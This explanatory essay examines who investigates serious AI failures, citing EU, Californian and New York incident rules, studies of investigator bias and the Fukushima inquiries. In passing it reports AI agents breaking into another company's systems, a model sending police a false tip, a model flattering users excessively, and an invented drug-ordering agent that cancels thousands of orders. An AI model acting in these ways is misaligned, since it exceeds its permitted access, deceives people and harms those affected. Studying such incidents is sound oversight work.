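# Independence and membership of bodies that investigate serious AI failures

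## What investigating bodies do and what makes them independent

A serious AI failure is an event in which an AI system causes major harm, comes close to causing it, or escapes the limits people set for it. An investigating body establishes what happened and why. It can be a permanent public agency, an inquiry that a government sets up for a single event, or a team inside the company that built the system. Aviation has had public investigating bodies for decades, but in AI, companies still do most of this work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigations that followed were voluntary. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara from that September, their limited scope left important questions open.

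Several accounts of the cause usually circulate after such an event, and a reader has to decide which of them deserves belief. The developer holds the logs and employs the engineers who understand the system, and it also has the most to lose from an unwelcome answer. Outside critics have less to lose and much less evidence to go on. Hardly anyone can test these accounts directly, because the evidence sits on the developer's servers. What a reader can check is who set the investigation up and on what terms. (Whether those terms change what investigators find is a separate, empirical question, and a harder one.)

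### Causes, blame and trust

People want three things from an investigation. They want to know what sequence of events and decisions led to the failure and what would prevent a similar one. They want to know who is legally to blame and what that party owes. And they want a reason to trust the system, the company or the regulator again.

A single body does a poor job of both preventing repeat failures and holding people accountable, mainly because of the effect on witnesses. An engineer who approved a test without cutting the agent's internet connection has good reason to explain how that happened if the interviewer's only task is to prevent a repeat. If the interviewer can also recommend a fine or a prosecution, the engineer's lawyer will advise silence. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries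 in the United States, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, a voluntary scheme will receive few admissions if it sends them straight to an agency that can impose fines. Their evidence is about reporting, so it applies to investigations only by analogy, though the fear that stops people from reporting would presumably stop witnesses from talking too. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the same problem with documents. A candid report lays out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and a plaintiff or prosecutor can use all of it.

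The jobs also differ in whether the investigator is looking for a broken rule or for causes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the company could not readily see why. Its best hypothesis was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. An investigator looking for a broken rule might find nothing in a case like that, while one looking for causes would have plenty to report.

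Restoring trust is a different task from finding causes. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. According to Hoefer, the police criticised the delay of roughly two months, a complaint that even a perfect technical explanation of the model's behaviour would not have addressed. Reassurance also has to come quickly and in public, whereas causal work is slow and often involves confidential material. In addition, a body whose task is to reassure has a motive to prefer the reassuring explanation.

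Aviation has long separated investigating accidents from assigning blame. The international rules, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, make prevention the sole objective of an investigation and leave blame to the courts. The drawbacks are that witnesses may have to tell their story twice and victims may read a long report on causes that names nobody as liable.

### Three families of investigating body

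Standing accident boards, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, employ permanent professional investigators under government-appointed leaders. A government or legislature picks the members of a temporary inquiry, often judges, former officials or academics, to investigate one event, and the inquiry's staff disbands afterwards. A post-mortem is an organisation's own written account of a failure, its causes and the remedies, written by employees, sometimes with outside help.

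People and organisations that are not members can also take part. A party is an organisation that provides an investigation with facts and engineers but has no vote on the findings, such as an aircraft manufacturer that helps an accident board read flight data. An assessor is an expert who advises an inquiry's members but makes no decisions. Members who reject the majority's findings can set out their own in a dissenting report.

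### Five controls

Independence means freedom from control by those under investigation. Almost every investigating body claims to have it, so the word alone is not much help. It becomes possible to check once it is split into five questions:

- Who appoints the investigators, and who can dismiss them before they finish?
- Who pays, and can the payer stop paying?
- Who grants access to the logs, the model, the documents and the staff?
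- Who sets the terms of reference, the written statement of what the investigation may examine, over what period and with what powers?
- Who has editorial control, the power to remove or change what the investigators publish?

Official definitions of independence tend to cover only some of these. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, defines an "independent external" person as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and free from its control in reaching conclusions. This definition covers money and largely protects the text, but it does not mention access or scope, so a reviewer could satisfy it while seeing only what the company chose to show.

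The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has separate articles on appointment and access for the outside experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate general-purpose models. Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, personnel and resources, along with any contracts between the expert and AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides. The Commission can demand access to everything the developer's own employees can access, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are looking at.

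Access matters a great deal when the system is an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a browser. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and cognitive errors such as a misread instruction. To test for these causes, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases usually lack the sensitive parts of this information, such as the agent's written reasoning. Partial access therefore seems to skew findings in a predictable direction. An investigator who has only the logs can see that the agent misread a message, but cannot tell whether its training made the misreading likely.

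An investigating body's independence depends less on where its money comes from than on who can withhold it. The EU's AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, can reclaim the full cost of its work from a company when it establishes a breach in a system it supervises. The company can therefore be made to pay for an investigation that it has no power to end.

Whoever writes the terms of reference can limit what an otherwise independent investigation reports. In an invented example, an AI agent that orders drugs for a chain of hospitals cancels four thousand orders in one night, and patients miss doses. The health ministry appoints a publicly funded panel of three people who have never dealt with Larkfield, the firm that built the agent. The panel can read every log and question every employee, and nobody else may change its report. But the ministry is in a hurry and adopts terms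 of reference drafted by Larkfield's lawyers, which limit the panel to "the events of 3 March". The panel works honestly and correctly finds that the agent mistook a supplier's timeout message for an instruction to cancel. Eight months earlier, Larkfield had retrained the agent to clear its queue faster, and an engineer had warned that it now cancelled any order it could not confirm. The warning falls outside the period, so the report omits it, and Larkfield's other customers keep using the same agent.

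None of the five controls measures impartiality, which is a member's readiness to follow the evidence whatever their ties or opinions. Because independence describes an arrangement rather than a person, a Larkfield engineer might be scrupulously impartial and still have no independence.

Conflicts of interest and prejudgment commonly put a member's impartiality in doubt. A conflict of interest is a tie of money, career or loyalty that gives the member a stake in the finding. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the member stands aside from all or part of the case. Prejudgment means deciding the question at issue before hearing the evidence. Most people who know enough to be useful already have views on the subject, and having such views is not prejudgment.

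The distinction between conflict of interest and prejudgment matters most for people who foresaw problems. An outside critic, who criticised the organisation publicly before the failure but never worked for it, can be wholly independent of it, so the only doubt is whether they have prejudged the case. A past dissenter, who objected from inside the organisation or its regulator and then lost the argument or left, may also have a conflict of interest, because a finding against the organisation would vindicate them. A check on contracts over the previous 12 months would not detect either problem.

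### Who investigates AI failures at the end of 2026

In most cases, the developer investigates a serious AI failure. The EU, California and New York all have laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but a report under these laws does not oblige anyone other than the developer to find out the cause.

One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems (those used in a sensitive area such as hiring, or as a safety component). Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority and then "perform the necessary investigations" itself. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which keeps the evidence intact for other investigators. The authority has seven days to take "appropriate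 measures", but the rule governing those measures covers withdrawing or recalling dangerous products and does not require an inquiry into causes.

Even this duty has little to apply to yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law redirected some reports from national authorities to the AI Office, chiefly those on systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Under the adopted text, the AI Office may investigate such a system, enter premises, copy records, question staff and bring in independent experts. But the procedure is for establishing blame. The AI Office needs a reasonable suspicion that the company has broken the Act before it can open an investigation, so a harmful failure in a compliant system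 would not be enough. The company can also offer binding commitments, and if the AI Office accepts them, it may close the matter before anyone has published a cause.

The AI Act's other reporting duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. *Article 55* requires their developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets out the details for companies that sign it. Signatories investigate the causes themselves and submit a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, which is when the company itself has adopted corrective measures. Companies may also show compliance without the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code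 of Practice* (2025).

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate one of these models, with outside experts if it chooses, when it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. An incident report might prompt an evaluation, but nothing obliges the Office to carry one out. GovAI reads the regime the same way. It says OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the July incident, but no independent external investigation had to follow.

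The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models, which are trained with very large amounts of computing, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally, but it need not give a cause. The office must review the report but has no duty to investigate, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law.

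The reporting threshold is also high. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count even if no one is injured, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to GovAI, California officials said the July incident fell below the threshold.

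New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Incident reports must contain the same information as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, may share them with other government bodies and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2028. Morrison Foerster lists no duty to investigate among the office's tasks. But the office has broad power to make rules, including extra reporting requirements, so it could at least ask developers what caused an incident.

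| Reporting duty | Position in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report | Who must look for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Little to apply to before December 2027 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (deadlines from the code) | In force; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 | 15 days for serious harm; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer, if it signed the code |
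| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nobody |

Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day three federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices include tamper-resistant logs, a root cause analysis and stronger controls before a system resumes operation. These steps appear to be for whoever runs the agent and to involve no outside investigator. According to *Congress moves at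 tech pace*, a July 2026 post, a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act would override the state incident reporting rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

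## Studies of whether findings change with who hires the investigator

Developers investigate most serious AI failures themselves, so it matters whether someone else would have reached a different finding. Comparing finished reports is a poor test because governments tend to set up independent inquiries into the worst and most suspicious failures. A harsher report from an independent body may only mean that it investigated a worse failure. A better test would give the same failure to two kinds of investigator chosen at random. Serious AI failures are too rare and varied for that, but researchers have run similar tests with pollution auditors and expert witnesses. Studies of bond ratings, factory inspections and drug trials provide weaker evidence on a larger scale.

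### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied how well this system worked and then changed it. Under the usual arrangement, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. These plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost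 roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new arrangement for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
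- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks", measuring the same pollutants again at the same places for a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants that had kept the usual arrangement, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

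Under the usual arrangement, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The pattern was especially blatant for airborne particles. Auditors reported 93% of the plants within the limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it, but in the back-checks 59% were over the limit. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. It did not stop the practice altogether, as auditors still placed 39% of the particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

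Perhaps the most telling result comes from the 15 of 34 auditing firms that worked under both arrangements in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new arrangement than at a plant that had hired it. This makes it hard to argue that the new arrangement merely attracted more honest auditors.

Plants in the new arrangement also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average also depends partly on a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and capping the top 1%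 of readings roughly halves the effect. Even so, this is stronger evidence than most studies of auditors offer, because it covers the pollution that better reporting was meant to reduce as well as the reporting itself.

The design cannot separate the effects of the bundle's parts, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Two comparisons, neither randomised, give some indication of what individual parts did. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, after falling during the first year. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently faced a back-check became more accurate at plants in the usual system, presumably because they realised they might be checked there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed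 fee can still take a side payment if nobody checks the readings, and an auditor who faces checks but hopes for repeat business still gains from a reputation for leniency.

The Gujarat experiment does not show whether choosing the auditor matters more than paying them, or whether either would have had much effect without the back-checks. A government that took over the appointment of AI investigators but never had anyone test their work would be adopting only part of what succeeded there.

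### Experts who lean towards their client

Much of an investigator's work is closer to reading a file and forming a judgment, as an expert witness does, than to taking a pollution reading, which a second person can repeat. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. They led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

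Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an elaborate deception. The researchers offered experts free training on two common instruments: the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, and the Static-99, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will offend again. Three weeks later, the experts returned for what they thought was paid work on a large legal case. A retired lawyer met with them for 15 minutes, posing as counsel for one side or the other. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that they were being deceived.

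On all three main files, experts on the prosecution's side gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those on the defence's side. The researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary disagreement would produce less than 3% of the time. Six points can matter because a score of 30 is the usual danger mark. The gap was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgment. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) puts the largest effect in the experiment at 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large.

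Every expert in the experiment worked for one side, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts exaggerated the danger, the defence's experts played it down, or both. It also cannot separate the effect of the fee from that of the lawyer's pep talk. A newer experiment, Otzipka and Volbert's *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026), added a neutral employer. It gave 159 people trained in assessing witness statements an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Each participant had a letter of engagement from one of three employers: the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court.

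Participants working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers and the court did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the allegation. They did differ in which evidence they picked as most important, which Otzipka and Volbert scored from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the alleged victim). Participants working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the alleged victim's lawyers, which only just reached statistical significance. The court's experts scored in between and were not reliably different from either side. Half of the participants had also worked through a structured comparison of rival hypotheses, a method intelligence analysts use to counter bias, but it made no measurable difference.

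This is weaker support than Murrie's result. More than half of the participants were students, the sample was smaller than planned, and two earlier teams had used identical materials and reached opposite results on whether the effect appears. However, these participants knew they were in a study, while Murrie's believed that a real offender's liberty was at stake. It seems that working for a side can bias expert judgment, but that the bias is often smaller than Murrie found and may affect experts' choice of evidence before it affects their conclusions.

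Random assignment also removes a source of bias, because experts normally choose their clients. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty about whose capital cases they would accept. Most, 140 of them, would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 18 would refuse only the prosecution, and none would refuse only the defence. On average, those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140. These are survey answers rather than records of cases, but they suggest that whoever hires an investigator is choosing from people who have already decided which clients they will accept.

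### Fees in bond ratings, factory audits and drug trials

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, which gave researchers a benchmark. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality.

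S&P's new business model was a single change at one agency, and it was not randomly assigned. A higher rating can also be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies charging issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies charging investors. On that paper's reading, the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found are consistent with better information. An agency that works for the issuer might, for example, see more of its books. A change in findings is therefore not enough to show bias without an independent measure of the truth, which the Gujarat researchers had and most others lack.

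Having investors pay for credit ratings, instead of the companies being rated, does not remove the conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings shifted with their investor client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating.

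*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 factory audits that big brands used to check whether their suppliers followed codes of conduct. The audits covered nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them were men.

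These findings are associations, and nobody counted the true violations. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from other suppliers, and a factory visited a second time by the same team may have fixed the problems found on the first visit. The results on training and experience are harder to dismiss, since better-trained people could plausibly notice more. If so, an independent body of novices might find fewer problems than experts who lack independence.

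The largest body of evidence concerns medical research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017 with literature searches up to 2015, reviews 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers graded the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship affected those results.

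Poor methods do not seem to explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies were no worse on most standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they were better at keeping participants or researchers unaware of who had received which treatment. Their conclusions matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83, although only six papers addressed this. The reviewers conclude that sponsorship brings a bias that cannot be detected with the usual checklists. One possible source is the choice of question, since a company can compare its drug with a weak rival in an otherwise sound trial. Companies may also mainly pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work, which would explain some of the gap without any bias in the research.

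### Deliberate bias and honest bias

Selling a clean pollution report without taking the readings is deliberate dishonesty, but Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that much of the damage from conflicts of interest among financial auditors comes from people who think they are being fair. On their account, an auditor who wants to keep a client accepts a favourable reading of an ambiguous entry because it seems reasonable, but looks for further evidence when the reading is unfavourable. Each judgment is defensible alone, but together they produce a slanted audit that the auditor sincerely believes.

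In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked participants to value a company while affiliated with one side in a negotiation over it. Participants slanted their valuations toward their own side even in private, when they were paid for accuracy. This suggests that they believed their estimates and weren't slanting them only to please their side.

Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively. Pacific Standard reports that after he and Boccaccini sent participants in their study their scores, the experts still thought the problem lay with somebody else. Those in public service suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using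 Structured Professional Judgment* cites surveys in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and named willpower and introspection as remedies, though neither is likely to do much about a bias people cannot detect in themselves.

Deliberate and unconscious bias call for different remedies. Checks and penalties should deter people who knowingly write down false numbers, and in Gujarat they apparently did. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work in which Bazerman, Moore and the economist George Loewenstein argued that auditors deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. They present their experiment as a test of whether better incentives could overcome such ties. The incentives largely did, but the auditing firms that changed their reporting from one plant to the next were probably misreporting deliberately rather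 than deceiving themselves. An engineer who sincerely believes that her own safety test was adequate has no false number to correct, so the more promising remedy is to have somebody without her ties make the judgment.

A cheaper and popular remedy is disclosure, in which investigators declare their ties so that readers can discount the findings accordingly. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure in an experiment. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they inflated their advice further, apparently because the warning made them feel freer to exaggerate. Participants who heard the warning discounted the advice too little, and their estimates were less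 accurate than those of participants who heard no warning. The experiment was a short game between strangers with no professional reputations to protect, so it does not show that disclosure usually backfires, but it gives a reason to doubt that disclosing who funded an incident report makes up for the funder's influence.

### What makes people believe an inquiry

People may disbelieve a body's accurate findings or believe its inaccurate ones. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) reports two online experiments, with 474 British participants, on what affects belief. All read a news story, based on a real case from the 1980s, about a harmful arthritis drug that the health authorities had been slow to withdraw. In the first experiment, some also read that the health minister had appointed a judge to hold a public inquiry. The appointment made no difference to how responsible participants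 held the minister.

In the second experiment, all participants read an assessment of how the health department had behaved. The assessment either cleared the department or criticised it, and came from either the judge's inquiry or a politician. Participants then rated how biased it was, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan reversed these ratings to get a ten-point credibility score.

| Who gave the assessment | Credibility when it cleared the department | Credibility when it criticised the department |
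|---|---|---|
| Judge-led inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician (the minister when clearing, the opposition leader when criticising) | 3.85 | 3.77 |

The judge's standing made the report more credible only when it was critical. A judge who cleared the department was hardly more credible than the minister defending it. The inquiry's report also did no more than the politicians' speeches to change whom people held responsible. Sulitzeanu-Kenan sees the same pattern in Lord Hutton's inquiry into the death of the British weapons expert David Kelly. Commentators praised Hutton's independence while they expected him to criticise the government, and many turned on him when his report largely cleared it.

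The experiment asked about accuracy separately. Participants rated the critical assessments as more accurate than the favourable ones (6.92 against 5.43 out of ten), and the inquiry's assessments as more accurate than the politicians' (6.68 against 5.78). These ratings are opinions about an altered story, so they don't show which assessment was right. Most readers also thought the critical version fit this story better, and another story might have reversed the result.

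In the inquiry conditions, the minister whose own department was under examination always appointed the judge, so readers who discounted a favourable report were arguably being sensible. Because Sulitzeanu-Kenan never varied the appointment, his results leave open whether people would have believed the same report from a judge the minister had not chosen. The results do count against using public approval to test whether an inquiry got its facts right.

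### From auditors and experts to incident investigators

None of these studies involved an AI failure or any kind of accident investigation. Their relevance to an AI incident depends on how closely the investigator's position resembles the one studied.

The studies apply most closely to an outside firm that an AI company picks and pays, and that hopes for more work from the same company. The Gujarat auditors were in that position. Employees who write a post-mortem have an even stronger tie, since their salaries and promotions depend on the company, and they may be judging decisions that they or their friends made. They would probably favor the company at least as much as an expert who had spent 15 minutes with a lawyer favored the side that hired them. Investigators on a standing accident board do not need the manufacturer's business, so the studies support the general case for such boards,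 but they show little about how well any particular one works.

The size of the effects should not carry over to investigations of AI failures. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, and hardly anybody acted on them. A serious AI failure attracts journalists, regulators and rival researchers, so an investigator who invented facts would run a real risk of exposure. The ratings experiment with sophisticated investors also suggests that scrutiny reduces bias. But outsiders can only check findings against evidence they can see, and the developer often holds the logs.

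Identifying the cause of a failure also takes more judgment than measuring pollution. In Murrie's study, the gap between the two sides' experts was wider on the instrument that relied more on the scorer's judgment, and an investigator deciding whether a failure was due to a misread instruction, a training change or a rushed launch has more discretion than either instrument allows. Investigators hired by an AI company might therefore get the timeline right and still give too little weight to the cause that embarrasses the client. In the medical studies, conclusions were more favorable than the results they were based on, which is a reason to compare an incident report's summary with the evidence in the report.

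Back-checks are harder to apply to AI failures. A second team can sometimes rerun an AI agent from saved logs and the same version of the model to see whether it fails in the same way, but managers' decision to launch cannot be rerun. The researchers in Gujarat paid auditors for accuracy, which is also difficult here because there is no agreed right answer to measure accuracy against. An investigating body can still preserve the evidence and let people who had no part in the first finding examine it.

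The experiments tested only some of the controls that make a body independent. They varied who appointed or paid the investigators, usually both together. They did not vary access, since the Gujarat auditors could visit the plant whoever had hired them and Murrie's experts all received the same files. They also did not test what happens when a company writes the terms of reference or edits the report. For AI systems, these untested controls may matter more than the fee. The experts in the forensic studies also worked alone, whereas an inquiry usually has several members who can challenge one another.

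Investigators can also be biased towards parties other than the company. The experts in Murrie's study tended to favour whichever party they thought had hired them, and the investor-paid ratings tended to favour investors. A panel chosen by a company's opponents, or a ministry anxious to show that its own rules had been adequate, could have no ties to the developer and still favour a particular conclusion.

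## Accidents that several bodies investigated separately

Occasionally several bodies with different ties investigate the same accident. These cases are the closest thing to repeating the controlled experiments on a real disaster, although the inquiries usually differ in more than the investigators' ties.

The fullest example is the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and its backup generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out nearly all the remaining power, so the operators could no longer cool the reactors properly. Fuel melted in three of them, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

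### Four investigations of Fukushima

Japan had four major investigations of the Fukushima nuclear accident, largely because the people behind each one distrusted the others. Prime Minister Naoto Kan's cabinet set up a committee led by Yotaro Hatamura, a professor who studied how failures happen. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed while Japan built its reactors, feared that Kan's committee would blame it and pressed for a separate commission under the Diet, Japan's parliament. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor, chaired this commission, known as NAIIC. Yoichi Funabashi, a former newspaper editor, organised a third inquiry through a new private foundation. The foundation refused donations from anyone directly involved in the accident and avoided working with universities, because power companies fund many of them. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO),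 investigated itself.

Lukner and Sakaki (2013), in *Lessons From Fukushima*, compared the four reports, which all came out in 2012.

| | TEPCO | Government committee | Private commission | Diet commission (NAIIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | The company | The prime minister | A private foundation | A panel of 30 members of the Diet |
| Members | Eight employees | Twelve, including academics, lawyers and politicians | Seven, including academics and a former prosecutor-general | Ten, including scientists, lawyers and a former ambassador |
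| Powers | Access to its own staff and records | None to compel, but the cabinet told everyone to cooperate | None; TEPCO's top executives refused interviews | Could ask the Diet to use its legal powers to obtain evidence |
| Could anyone have foreseen it? | No, the tsunami was too large to anticipate | Yes, it was preventable | Yes, and TEPCO had dismissed a warning | Yes, all the direct causes were foreseeable |
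| The regulator | Had approved TEPCO's safety measures, but failed to pass on a US guideline | Prepared too little; the report seldom explains why | Short of money and expertise, with unclear duties | Had fallen under the industry's control |
| Earthquake damage to vital equipment | None that mattered | Unlikely; the tsunami was the probable cause | Unlikely | Possible at Unit 1 |

Only TEPCO concluded that nobody could have foreseen the accident. The private commission reported that in 2006 one of the company's own departments had presented a simulation of a tsunami larger than the plant's designers had assumed, and that senior managers had rejected it as "academic".

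TEPCO appointed seven outside experts to verify its findings, but they had little control over the work. Their chairman, Genki Yagawa, attended none of the company team's hundreds of interviews. He said that TEPCO had simply hired his panel, which had no authority, and that he trusted the company's representatives because they were not the kind of people who lie. According to Lukner and Sakaki, his main contribution was to advise the team to soften its criticism of the prime minister and avoid directly contradicting the government's committee.

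In October 2012, four months after publishing its final report, TEPCO admitted that the disaster had been preventable. It said it had known about necessary safety improvements long before the tsunami, and had failed to act because it feared the political, economic and legal consequences. Missing information therefore does not fully explain the first report's error. The company's situation had changed since that report. The public had reacted badly to it, and TEPCO wanted permission to restart reactors at another plant. It had set up a new internal task force under a monitoring committee that included a former head of the US nuclear regulator and Masafumi Sakurai, a member of the Diet's commission. By then a confession probably served the company better than a denial, but the second account, unlike the first, agreed with what three outside bodies had found.

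The government's committee, known as ICANPS, criticised TEPCO firmly and held almost 800 interviews, but it was vague about why the regulators had failed. It described a "myth of safety" among operators and officials without explaining its origins, and it did not discuss the close ties between officials and power companies. The committee was appointed by a prime minister and might be suspected of going easy on the state. If it did, it was not in the way the opposition had expected, because describing those ties would mostly have embarrassed the opposition's own past governments. The way the committee organised its work may also have contributed to the gaps. According to ICANPS, its members discussed creating a team to examine legal regulation but decided that the existing teams already covered what they needed for their recommendations.

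The Diet's commission (NAIIC) went much further. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In one example from NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, told power companies that they need not plan for a complete loss of electricity at a plant, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. The agency did not respond to several requests for evidence about this, and the commission obtained it only by using its legal powers.

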